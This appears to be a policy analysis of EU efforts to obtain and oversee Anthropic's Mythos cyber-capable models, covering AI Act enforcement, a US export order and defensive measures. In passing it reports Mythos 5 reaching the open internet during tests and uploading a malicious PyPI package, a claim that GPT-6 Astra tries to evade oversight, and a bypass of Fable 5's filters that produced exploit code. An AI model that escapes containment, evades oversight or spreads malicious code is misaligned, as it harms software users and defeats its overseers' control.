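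Timing is another obstacle to a fine. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, and the Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August. The duties already applied in July, but a fine would be much easier to defend in court if the Commission could show that the underlying failure, such as a poor risk assessment, continued after 2 August.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and a company that does not sign has to show compliance by other means. Anthropic had signed by May. At the 6 May hearing, Sioli said she hoped Anthropic would take every precaution needed to keep its commitments in the code before any public release of Mythos.

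The code is more specific than Article 55 about outside testing. According to the European Commission's July action plan, signatories must test their models themselves and also have qualified, independent external evaluators test them. Signatories also send the AI Office a Model Report on a model's systemic risks and what the company has done about them. They must attach any available reports from external evaluators, so the AI Office can see outside test results without running the tests.

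This could have given the AI Office better evidence on Mythos. AISI had tested the model, and if Anthropic had a written report from AISI and had to file a Model Report, it would have had to pass on AISI's findings. But companies file these reports for models they are putting on the market, so this too depends on whether Mythos was on the EU market. The company also generally chooses the evaluator. Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, and the code would not oblige it to bring AISI back if another qualified evaluator did the work. The Commission plans to propose criteria for who counts as qualified.

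The Act's market test does not easily support Regnier's view that the code also covers services not offered in Europe. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not merely for breaking a voluntary code. A company that broke the code would still lose its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act, and the Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

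The code also supports part of what Anthropic did, because it lists releasing a model to users in stages as an example of a safety measure. The Commission would therefore struggle to argue that restricting Mythos was in itself a breach, even though the restriction frustrated European banks.

### Why the powers do not help banks or ENISA directly

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office access a model only to check compliance or investigate systemic risk. If the Office had used it to access Mythos on 2 August, it could have measured how well the model attacks a simulated bank, but it could not have let a real bank use that access to search its own payment software for flaws. Any outside experts involved must keep what they learn confidential.

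The same applies to ENISA. The Commission could conceivably ask someone with ENISA's expertise to help with an evaluation, but that person could use the model only for the evaluation. ENISA needs the company's agreement to use the model to search for flaws in European software, and it got Mythos 5 through such an agreement.

Article 93 lets the Commission take a model off the market or limit its availability, but not order a company to supply it to anyone. The Commission's planned guidance on access for European defenders will not oblige companies to supply them.

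An evaluation could still help banks indirectly. If the AI Office found that a model could reliably break into a common type of banking system, it could require the company to reduce the risk, and national authorities would know what to prepare for. But the evaluation would not let banks use the model themselves, which is what Cuerpo had wanted for European companies.

### The first requests for information

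The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk also got questions about their duties under Article 55.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the recipients. Some leading companies got no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The Commission sent separate questions about copyright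 to more than 30 companies. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine.

On 9 October Virkkunen spoke at a special meeting that the scientific panel held on models that had escaped human control. According to Constantin, she said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. In an interview published three days later, she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

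Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and was asking about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, but she did not name any company. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. If the answers to the formal requests are insufficient too, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance.

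The Commission followed up in November. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security and risk assessments. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had gained the power to demand access to a model four months earlier, but had apparently not used it on either company.

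Staffing may be part of the reason. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the model evaluation unit at 36 people when the powers began. They have to cover every major provider and risks such as biological weapons as well as hacking. In April, AI Office officials told Politico that their office was understaffed and lacked the authority to respond to a major crisis. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted that by October the Commission faced public criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

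The order of the steps also explains some of the delay. For a compliance check, the AI Office has to try requesting information before it can demand access to a model, and a company that intends to appeal will look for any step that officials skipped. But the AI Office could have opened an investigation of systemic risk without waiting for the replies. In November, several campaign groups, two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties still rely on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

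## From Anthropic's June offer to testing in September

ENISA got Mythos 5 by agreement with Anthropic, apparently without use of the AI Act's new powers. Anthropic made its offer on the last weekend of May. The Commission confirmed on 10 September, 102 days later, that the agency was testing the model. A US export order interrupted the talks in June, but it was in force for only 18 of the 102 days.

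### The visit to San Francisco

Commission officials went to San Francisco at the end of May to ask for access to Mythos. Bloomberg expected the meeting on Thursday 28 May, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* dates it to 29 May. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

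Anthropic answered within about three days, which suggests that it had largely decided before the visit. ENISA was probably part of the expansion that the company announced on 2 June, after weeks of talks with the US government. The Commission had been pressing for access since April, so its lobbying may still have helped get ENISA included.

Officials' statements were more cautious than the headlines. On 1 June, Reuters (2026) quoted Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, as welcoming "the latest developments on potential future access". An ENISA source told Agence Europe that nobody had confirmed the access yet. An ENISA official also said the agency did not have active access at that point, Digital Watch reported.

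### What the two sides had to agree

The best-documented restriction is the limit to defensive use. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reported at the time of the offer that this limit applied to all Glasswing members.

According to anonymous sources cited by Agence Europe and heise online, the other points under discussion were secure access on the European side and the extent of Anthropic's own access to EU systems.

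Anthropic needed to be confident that nobody could steal ENISA's login, especially after outsiders had got into Mythos Preview in April. ENISA had to protect any confidential European code it sent to the model, as well as answers describing unfixed flaws. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If Anthropic wanted a similar rule for Mythos, ENISA had good reason to ask who could read the data.

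Some reporting on the terms was guesswork. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* described the June talks as an attempt to find an arrangement that the US Commerce Department would also accept. That is plausible, but the Commission had confirmed only the meeting and the general subject of the talks. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes an agreement in early June to give ENISA Mythos 5, but at that point Anthropic had only made an offer and had not yet released the model.

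It is still unclear how long ENISA will have access, how much it may use the model and whether it may pass its findings to the AI Office.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government sent it a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

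The letter was an "is informed" notice, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The Commerce Department uses these notices to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Here, "export" covered both sending the models out of the United States and releasing them to a foreign national inside the country. American rules call the second a "deemed export" because they treat it as an export to that person's home country. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, there was no known earlier case of the US using export controls against a particular frontier model.

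The department cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the ban covered organisations incorporated outside the US and everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including Greek analysts at ENISA.

It is doubtful whether the department had the power to do this. Someone who uses a model over the internet sends requests and gets answers, but never receives the model's weights or code. The department's export bureau had said in 2016 that merely having "potential access" to a technology does not count as a release of it. It had also treated cloud computing as a service that the export rules do not cover.

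The department could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them (distillation). Harvard Law Review found this unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from them. By the same logic, the mere possibility of distillation should not turn ordinary use of a model into an export.

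These arguments did little to help ENISA in practice. The clearest objections concern foreigners inside the United States, and ENISA is based in Greece. The courts were also too slow to help. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, 11 days after Anthropic switched the models off, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

### What alarmed Washington

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. With the right prompt, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

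Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration took the matter more seriously and thought Anthropic had not taken it seriously when Amazon raised it. In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis cites a Politico report that senior officials judged the problem dangerous enough to want the model taken down. He also cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document that caused the alarm misleading.

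Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But other researchers with Amazon's report could check Anthropic's claim by giving GPT-5.5 the same prompts, and the officials' later doubts support that claim.

Mythos 5 lacks the filters that Amazon's researchers bypassed, but the order presumably covered it because it has the same underlying model as the public product that uses them. The problem with the public product therefore delayed Mythos 5, a restricted product that ENISA was hoping to use.

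### How a ban on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

The order allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because the ban took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

An American customer could have foreign users too. Companies build models into their own software, as Greenberg Traurig pointed out, so a request from an American firm's coding tool might come from a contractor in Poland. To comply, Anthropic would have needed to know who was behind each request, including requests that software sent automatically.

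The government appears to have been content with a complete shutdown. According to reports Christakis cites, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, and finally gave it a ninety-minute ultimatum.

The order did not cover Mythos Preview, the older model. The American companies Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, confirmed that they still had it. Anonymous sources said that banks and other technology firms did too, according to OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*. It is unclear how many of Glasswing's foreign members kept the preview, or whether all those Anthropic had admitted ten days earlier had started using it.

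### Had ENISA lost access?

ENISA almost certainly had no access to Mythos before the US order. Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* named it among the Glasswing participants that lost access after the order, and Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, also described it as cut off. But Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* listed it among invited organisations that could not get access. All three articles relayed the same Bloomberg report.

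The order very likely blocked access that ENISA was still negotiating. The best evidence is the ENISA official's statement in early June that the agency did not have active access. ENISA could have gained access in the ten days or so between that statement and the order, but this is very unlikely. It was due to meet Anthropic on 18 June, six days after the order, to continue talks about access. By then, according to The Next Web, the Commission had still not said whether ENISA would join Glasswing, or on what terms.

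But Anthropic could apparently have given ENISA Mythos Preview in June without breaking the order. The preview was the only Mythos model that Glasswing members were using when Anthropic made its offer. The most likely explanation for the delay is that the two sides had not finished the security arrangements. Anthropic may also have been reluctant to give any Mythos model to a foreign agency just after the Commerce Department had banned foreigners from using the latest one.

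The two sides had arranged the 18 June meeting before the order. What they agreed there, if anything, is unclear.

### American organisations got Mythos 5 back first

On 26 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that it could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the organisations as American, so staff at ENISA could not use the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported.

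The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. European users could therefore lose access again because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government.

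After 30 June, the order no longer required Anthropic to have a licence to give ENISA access to Mythos 5. But the company wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the US government to expand access to more of Glasswing's American and international partners. The Commission confirmed ENISA's access 72 days later. It is unclear how much of that time was spent on talks with the US government and how much on the secure arrangements that ENISA had needed since the start of June.

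The US government got much better terms than the EU. Anthropic promised the government's evaluators expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and said they could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them. The Commission could not confirm ENISA's access to Mythos 5 until three months after the model's release.

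### Kill switch or wrong tool?

Many European politicians saw the order as proof that Washington could cut Europe off from American technology whenever it chose. The French MP Philippe Latombe called it a clear case of a "kill switch". Christakis lists similar reactions across French politics, from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left. Regnier also said the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, but that European measures should not discriminate against partners. The German Marshall Fund concluded that Europe's cyber defenders and essential services need alternatives in case the US restricts access again.

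Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees with the kill-switch reading. He argues that officials wanted to stop everyone from using models they thought were unsafe, and that export controls were the strongest legal tool immediately available. Those controls work by nationality. The main alternatives fitted badly:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad.
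- The Defense Production Act is mainly for directing what companies produce, and does not clearly allow the government to recall a product.
- No American law gives a regulator the power to recall AI software, as the Food and Drug Administration can with some products.

Christakis also points out that European authorities would have come under pressure to act if they had received a credible warning about a powerful model. But he criticises Washington for its secrecy, for failing to warn allies, and for basing the ban on nationality. He considers nationality a poor guide to danger, since the ban covered a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal.

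He is probably right about the motive, because there is no public evidence that anyone in Washington meant to harm Europe. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts called for an end to the restrictions, so the dispute did not simply divide Europe from the United States.

His argument that Americans lost the models too is weaker after 26 June. When the government began to relax the order, it let American organisations have Mythos 5 before friendly governments. This may have been simple caution, since officials could check American organisations more easily, but it gave Europeans a better reason to complain than the original shutdown had.

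The motive also matters less to a European hospital than to a diplomat, because a hospital that relies on a model to check its software needs a backup whether the US government switches the model off out of hostility or concern for safety. Choosing OpenAI would not remove the problem. Thomas and colleagues reported that OpenAI had delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners.

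### The announcement on 10 September

Regnier announced on 10 September that ENISA "has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is now testing it", according to AFP. He attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which declined to comment. Newman reported that ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber, a later version of the security model OpenAI had offered in May, and had also received GPT-6 Astra.

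The Commission had gained the power to demand access to models 39 days earlier. The Next Web pointed out that the Commission has not said whether that power, or pressure from MEPs, led to the agreement. The power does not cover defensive work, so it can have helped only indirectly. Anthropic may have wanted good relations with the Commission, or the two sides may just have finished the arrangements they had been discussing since June.

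The day before the announcement, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of code that programmers use in their own software. ENISA supports countries and organisations that might have to deal with such a package, so it had reason to study how the model behaved as well as which software flaws it could find.

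### Comparing 156 days with seven

ENISA waited much longer for Mythos than for GPT-6 Astra, but the size of the gap depends on where the count starts.

| Starting point | Days to 10 September |
|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, 7 April | 156 |
| Anthropic makes its offer, by 31 May | 102 |
| Anthropic releases Mythos 5, 9 June | 93 |
| US lifts the export controls, 30 June | 72 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 7 |

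These figures are upper limits, because 10 September is the day the Commission confirmed access and ENISA may have logged in earlier. If it did so a few days earlier, the figures for Mythos would barely change, but the one for GPT-6 Astra could halve.

The 156-day figure measures how long the EU spent trying to get any Mythos model. It starts with Mythos Preview and ends with Mythos 5, so it is less useful for comparing the companies. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts from the release of Mythos 5, which is fairer. By that measure, ENISA waited up to 93 days for Anthropic's model and up to seven days for OpenAI's.

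Even that comparison favours OpenAI, because ENISA had a partnership with the company by 22 June and had also received GPT-5.6-Cyber. Adding another model may have required little new negotiation, but ENISA had to agree with Anthropic on security and data before it could use its first model from the company.

OpenAI made its offer on 11 May and had a partnership with ENISA within 42 days. Anthropic's offer took up to 102 days to lead to confirmed testing, or up to 84 excluding the period of the export order. The end points differ, since ENISA may have signed with OpenAI weeks before it used a model. Still, OpenAI probably got an EU agency started faster, and only OpenAI approached the EU publicly with an offer.

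Anthropic may have taken longer because its model needed stricter security, because ENISA was slow to prepare its own systems, or because of the US government's intervention. The dates do not show which company was more open to scrutiny. If ENISA received GPT-6 Astra with the filters that ordinary customers get, seven days would be unimpressive, because a slower company that supplied a model with fewer filters could have let ENISA test more.

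A better test of Anthropic would be how quickly it gives ENISA new versions now that an arrangement exists.

### What ENISA got

The six questions for judging access give a more useful picture of the September result than the announcement does.

| Question | Mythos 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | ENISA | ENISA |
| Which version? | Mythos 5, but not 5.1 | OpenAI's latest model at the time |
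| Which safeguards? | Not disclosed | Not reported |
| For what purpose? | Defence only | Not reported |
| Since when? | By 10 September | Between 3 and 10 September |
| Who can withdraw it? | Anthropic, or the US through export controls | OpenAI, and probably the US by the same means |

Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) also reported that the agency still had no access to version 5.1. Anthropic does not seem to have singled out the EU, because AISI, an early testing partner, reportedly did not get 5.1 either.

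ENISA's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 limits what it can learn. The Next Web reported that 5.1 has different safeguards from Mythos 5, so tests of when Mythos 5 refuses a request may reveal little about when 5.1 would. Tests of how well Mythos 5 finds flaws should be a better guide, because Anthropic's own tests showed 5.1 to be at least as good at hacking. If Mythos 5 finds a flaw in a European payment system, 5.1 could probably find it too.

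The undisclosed configuration matters most when the model fails at a task. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as having "fewer safeguards" than Fable 5, so it may still have some. If the model does not produce an exploit that ENISA asks for, ENISA needs to know whether the task was too hard or a filter stopped it, because an attacker might get round the filter. ENISA may well know which filters are on, but outsiders cannot interpret its results properly until it says which.

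The limit to defensive use is harder to interpret. ENISA can presumably search software for flaws and measure how many of the model's reports are false alarms. Glasswing's members may also attack their own systems to find weak points, so a test on a practice network that ENISA owns might count as defence, but measuring how much help the model would give a criminal probably would not.

In June, Regnier wanted "a clear picture on the potential risks" of Mythos. Defensive work gives part of that picture, since a model that finds many flaws for ENISA could also find them for an attacker. The Next Web suggested that a European agency could now also check OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight. For that, ENISA would need specially designed tests and terms that allow them. Such testing is also closer to the AI Office's role than to ENISA's.

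By September the EU had defensive access to Mythos through one agency, which was most of what the 30 MEPs had asked for in May. This access did not give the AI Office its own means of evaluating the model or let European banks use it.

### ENISA's access since September

Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic had updated ENISA's access by December. If ENISA still had only Mythos 5 then, it was two versions behind.

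Anthropic's October changes to its verification programme may have given ENISA a route to Mythos 5.1. ENISA should have moved into the highest tier if it had become a full member of Glasswing by then, as Bloomberg's sources expected in June. But in September Regnier mentioned only access to Mythos 5, not membership of Glasswing.

It is also unclear what ENISA's tests have found. The agency released two publications on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026), but neither was an obvious place for the results. One is an index of how well prepared member states are for cyberattacks, and the other is a report on threats during 2025, before Anthropic had announced any Mythos model.

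ENISA has good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, but it could publish, without helping attackers, how many flaws each model found, how many false alarms it raised and how much the searches cost. A European hospital or bank deciding which model to apply for would find those figures more useful than the news that ENISA has access.

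## Protecting systems without access and preparing for the next model

A European bank or hospital without access to Mythos could still do a lot to protect itself in May. It could install patches faster, take old systems off the internet, search its own code with models already on sale, and ask Project Glasswing's members what they had found. Most of these steps would have been worth taking even if Anthropic had never built Mythos.

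### Patching faster and exposing less

CERT-EU, which helps protect the EU's own institutions, urged organisations on 21 April to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems within days. Its advice, *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, came two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It says companies typically install patches in cycles of 30 to 60 days because they first need to test whether a patch will break a working system.

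If patches come out at a steady rate, a bank that installs them every 60 days leaves the average patch waiting for 30 days. Weekly installation would cut the average wait to three and a half days. Waiting is dangerous because attackers compare the program before and after an update, use the changed lines to find the flaw, and build an exploit to use on anyone who has not updated yet.

Faster patching can't protect a system against a flaw that has no patch. CERT-EU cited a Google estimate that attackers now begin exploiting a flaw seven days before its patch comes out, on average. In 2018, they began 63 days after. The current average includes only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few used secretly for months could lower it a lot, so patching is still useful. But a bank also needs other defences.

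The simplest defence is to give attackers less to reach. CERT-EU advised organisations to shut down internet services they do not need, remove old systems and divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. A hospital with few technical staff can put a managed security service in front of its systems. The service can block a known attack within hours while the hospital waits to install the patch.

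Many break-ins do not start with a software flaw. CERT-EU reported that 32% of the intrusions the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with an exploit. In its annual threat report, ENISA (2026) attributed a larger share, 60.4%, of unauthorised access to organisations in the EU to exploited vulnerabilities. On either figure, a hospital without Mythos can still prevent many attacks by protecting its staff's logins.

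### Searching code with models already on sale

CERT-EU started using publicly available models to search software for flaws before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its system uses several AI agents, each looking for a different type of flaw. The agents map the target, read its source code, try to exploit what they find and record their discoveries in a shared knowledge base. The system writes a patch for each confirmed flaw and can submit the patch to the developers for review.

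CERT-EU reported that the system consistently found real, exploitable flaws in production-grade software. This is good evidence that a European authority could do useful work without Mythos. But CERT-EU did not publish how many flaws the system found or missed, so nobody can compare it with Mythos on that basis.

Such searches can be cheap. In a 2025 competition organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency, seven teams' AI systems found 54 flaws in 54 million lines of code within four hours, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Checking the results is harder. In April HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, stopped accepting new reports to its scheme for widely used internet software. AI-generated reports, some valid and some worthless, had overwhelmed the people who had to check them and fix the flaws.

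CERT-EU also had specialists in attacks, AI and incident response working together. A large bank can assemble a team like that, but a small hospital would have to buy the service.

### Learning from organisations that had Mythos

From mid-May, Anthropic allowed Glasswing's members to share their findings more widely. CPO Magazine reported that an unnamed American bank that had been testing Mythos was invited to brief eurozone banks on some of its findings.

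A briefing like this is most useful when both banks use the same product. If the American bank finds a flaw in a database that a Spanish bank also runs, the Spanish bank can restrict access to the database until a patch arrives. A list of mistakes in the American bank's own payment software is less useful, although the Spanish bank could check its own software for similar mistakes.

A European bank without access still depends on which software others choose to search and what they share. An American bank has no reason to examine software that only European banks use.

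### "Not an excuse for inaction"

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, did not want them to wait for Mythos. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, called the model "a game-changer in cybersecurity" in an interview on 13 May (ECB, *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint*, 2026). He regretted that eurozone banks did not have it, but said that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction". He expected similar capabilities to spread soon, perhaps very soon, which he thought made it more urgent for banks without Mythos to act.

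Elderson told banks to use the AI tools they already had to look for flaws, and to fix even minor ones right away because, he said, Mythos can quickly combine several of them into a serious attack. For example, one flaw might reveal the names of staff accounts, another might let an outsider reset a password, and a third might let an ordinary account read an administrator's files. A bank that rates each flaw separately might leave all three for the next regular update, although together they would let an outsider take over the system.

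This advice is hard to follow because a bank cannot treat every flaw as urgent. Staff who spend a week on minor flaws have less time for serious ones, and each hurried patch could break something. CERT-EU's rule is easier to follow because it puts critical flaws in exposed systems first. A bank could combine the two approaches by moving minor flaws up the list when they are in exposed systems or could help an intruder reach its payment systems.

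Elderson also warned that attackers might hit infrastructure that banks depend on, such as power or telecoms, so even a bank with perfect software could have to stop operating. He told banks to update their emergency plans for this and to watch how the priorities of banks with Mythos were changing.

The ECB followed up on 7 July with a letter asking the large banks it supervises for action plans, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*. The letter relied on DORA, the EU's law on digital security in finance, and listed patching and externally exposed systems among the short-term priorities.

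Although the ECB could not get banks access to Mythos, they could still do what Elderson had asked, which was to use existing tools and patch faster. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* nonetheless objected in May that European supervisors were pressing banks to act without being able to give them the tool they needed, since DORA gives nobody a right to the model.

### Did the delay leave Europe exposed?

People working in European cybersecurity disagreed about how much the lack of Mythos mattered. At the Parliament hearing on 6 May, Hans de Vries said that companies were already patching with less sophisticated models, and Despina Spanou wanted attention to go to basic security and future models as well as access to Mythos.

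Spanou's argument has held up well. GPT-5.5 was already on sale, and by September Anthropic and OpenAI had both released stronger models. A bank that spent the spring improving its patching would have been better prepared for all of them, whereas access to Mythos Preview would soon have meant access to an outdated model.

Austria's national computer emergency team was more dismissive. In an outline published on 1 June, CERT.at (2026) called Mythos "a genius PR stunt" ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares. It argued that other leading models were about as capable and that models anyone can download would catch up within a few months. This was partly right, since by July the Chinese model Kimi K3 had begun to catch up in simulated attacks, though not in building exploits. Mythos could also be unusually capable even if Anthropic exaggerated its importance.

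That summer, a paper from ENISA (2026) warned that frontier AI models were shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. But ENISA also thought that existing models could produce comparable results in the hands of skilled experts, according to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era*. Organisations without such experts have the most to gain from a model that needs less expert help.

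Others thought Europe was missing flaws that Americans could already find. ECB president Christine Lagarde said in May that Europe was at a disadvantage without Mythos, according to Politis' *ECB Urges Banks To Prepare for AI-Assisted Cyberattacks*. Reuters' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) reported that large American banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses the model had flagged. American security agencies said in June that Mythos had found exploitable flaws in highly sensitive government systems in only a few hours, according to Euronews (2026). European banks and ministries probably had similar weaknesses but could not use Mythos to check for them.

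But the phrase "known flaws" fits weaknesses in shared software better than weaknesses in an American bank's own software, which a European bank does not use. Of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by 22 May, about 455 were still unpatched, and most European users of the software did not know about them. A Glasswing member could find some of the same flaws with Mythos and switch off the affected features until a patch arrived, while a European bank would not have known that it needed to.

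De Vries was right that defenders without Mythos had useful tools, but that does not show that the older models would have found the same flaws. Those models were much worse at building exploits. CERT-EU pointed out that Mythos Preview built working exploits for Firefox flaws 181 times in a test where its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice.

A direct comparison would do much to settle the argument. Testers would run Mythos Preview and the models available in May on the same European software, with the same budget, and have experts confirm the results. If Mythos found 100 serious flaws and the other models found 90 of them, Europe would have lost little by waiting, but the delay would look much worse if the other models found only 40 of them.

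ENISA is well placed to do something similar with newer models. According to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), the agency had access in October to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and was testing a couple of Chinese ones.

A missed flaw causes harm only if someone exploits it before the owner fixes it. There appears to be no public case of an attack through a flaw that a European organisation missed but could have found with Mythos. This is weak evidence that the delay in access was harmless, because victims rarely publish how attackers got in, and investigators cannot easily tell which model would have found a flaw first.

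ENISA's latest annual threat report covers incidents in 2025, so it cannot be used to answer the question. The next one should be the first to cover the months when American companies had the model but European ones did not.

### A blueprint for access

The Commission's main response to the Mythos episode was the Action Plan it published on 7 July. Henna Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would accompany it. The Record identified a "European Blueprint for structured access" as the plan's most significant measure.

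The blueprint is to be a guidance document by the Commission and ENISA on how AI companies can give European organisations models with advanced hacking skills. Under the plan, it should include:

- criteria for different types of organisation, such as EU institutions, national authorities, infrastructure operators, security firms and researchers
- security criteria, so that the access does not create undue risk
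- a process for getting access to eligible organisations faster
- a way for companies to tell the EU early about planned access programmes
- a way for organisations that have a model to share what they learn
- measures for when a company or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access

The European Commission wrote in the plan that the blueprint "will not introduce new obligations for providers". Anthropic could therefore agree with the blueprint and still choose different users.

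The blueprint could have saved time in May. Anthropic had chosen its first users mainly by the reach of their software, which left out most European public bodies. With agreed criteria, the Commission could have given Anthropic a list of suitable organisations and the security standards they met. Anthropic and ENISA might then have had less to negotiate after the company's offer at the end of the month. But the blueprint would not have overcome the White House's objection to adding more users.

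Early notice might have helped even more. If Anthropic had told the Commission about Project Glasswing a month before announcing it, officials could have proposed European members before it started. Anthropic would still have had to be willing to share its plans.

The contingency measures would not have helped in May, when the EU had no access to lose, but they would have been useful in June, when an American export order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models worldwide. Under the plan, the blueprint is to define what the EU should do in such a case. A useful measure would be for organisations to keep a second model ready, preferably from a developer in another country, and test in advance whether it can do the same work.

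The Commission also plans to explore buying access jointly with member states. This would have achieved little in May, because Anthropic did not sell Mythos to everyone who could pay. It could help more now that companies accept applications from a wider range of users. A group of hospitals could share the cost of a model and of the experts who check its findings. A large joint order would also give the EU more bargaining power than a single agency has.

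### Two places to test models

ENISA and the Joint Research Centre (JRC) are building the platform for testing AI on defensive tasks. Companies and authorities will be able to try models on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, without risking real systems. A power company could see whether a model finds a planted flaw in a copy of its control system, and whether the model's patch makes the copy fail. The Commission wants to adapt existing ranges where it can, and build new ones only for sectors that have none.

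The platform will not supply the models. Participants bring their own access keys, pay their own costs and choose their own testing methods. ENISA will combine the outcomes, and companies that contribute ranges may receive summaries. A hospital without access to Mythos therefore could not try it on the platform, though it might benefit from what others learned.

If the platform had existed in May, European companies with access to GPT-5.5 could have measured how well it worked on banking or hospital systems. ENISA could have combined their results into early evidence on whether the models Europe already had were good enough, though the platform would not have brought Mythos to Europe any sooner.

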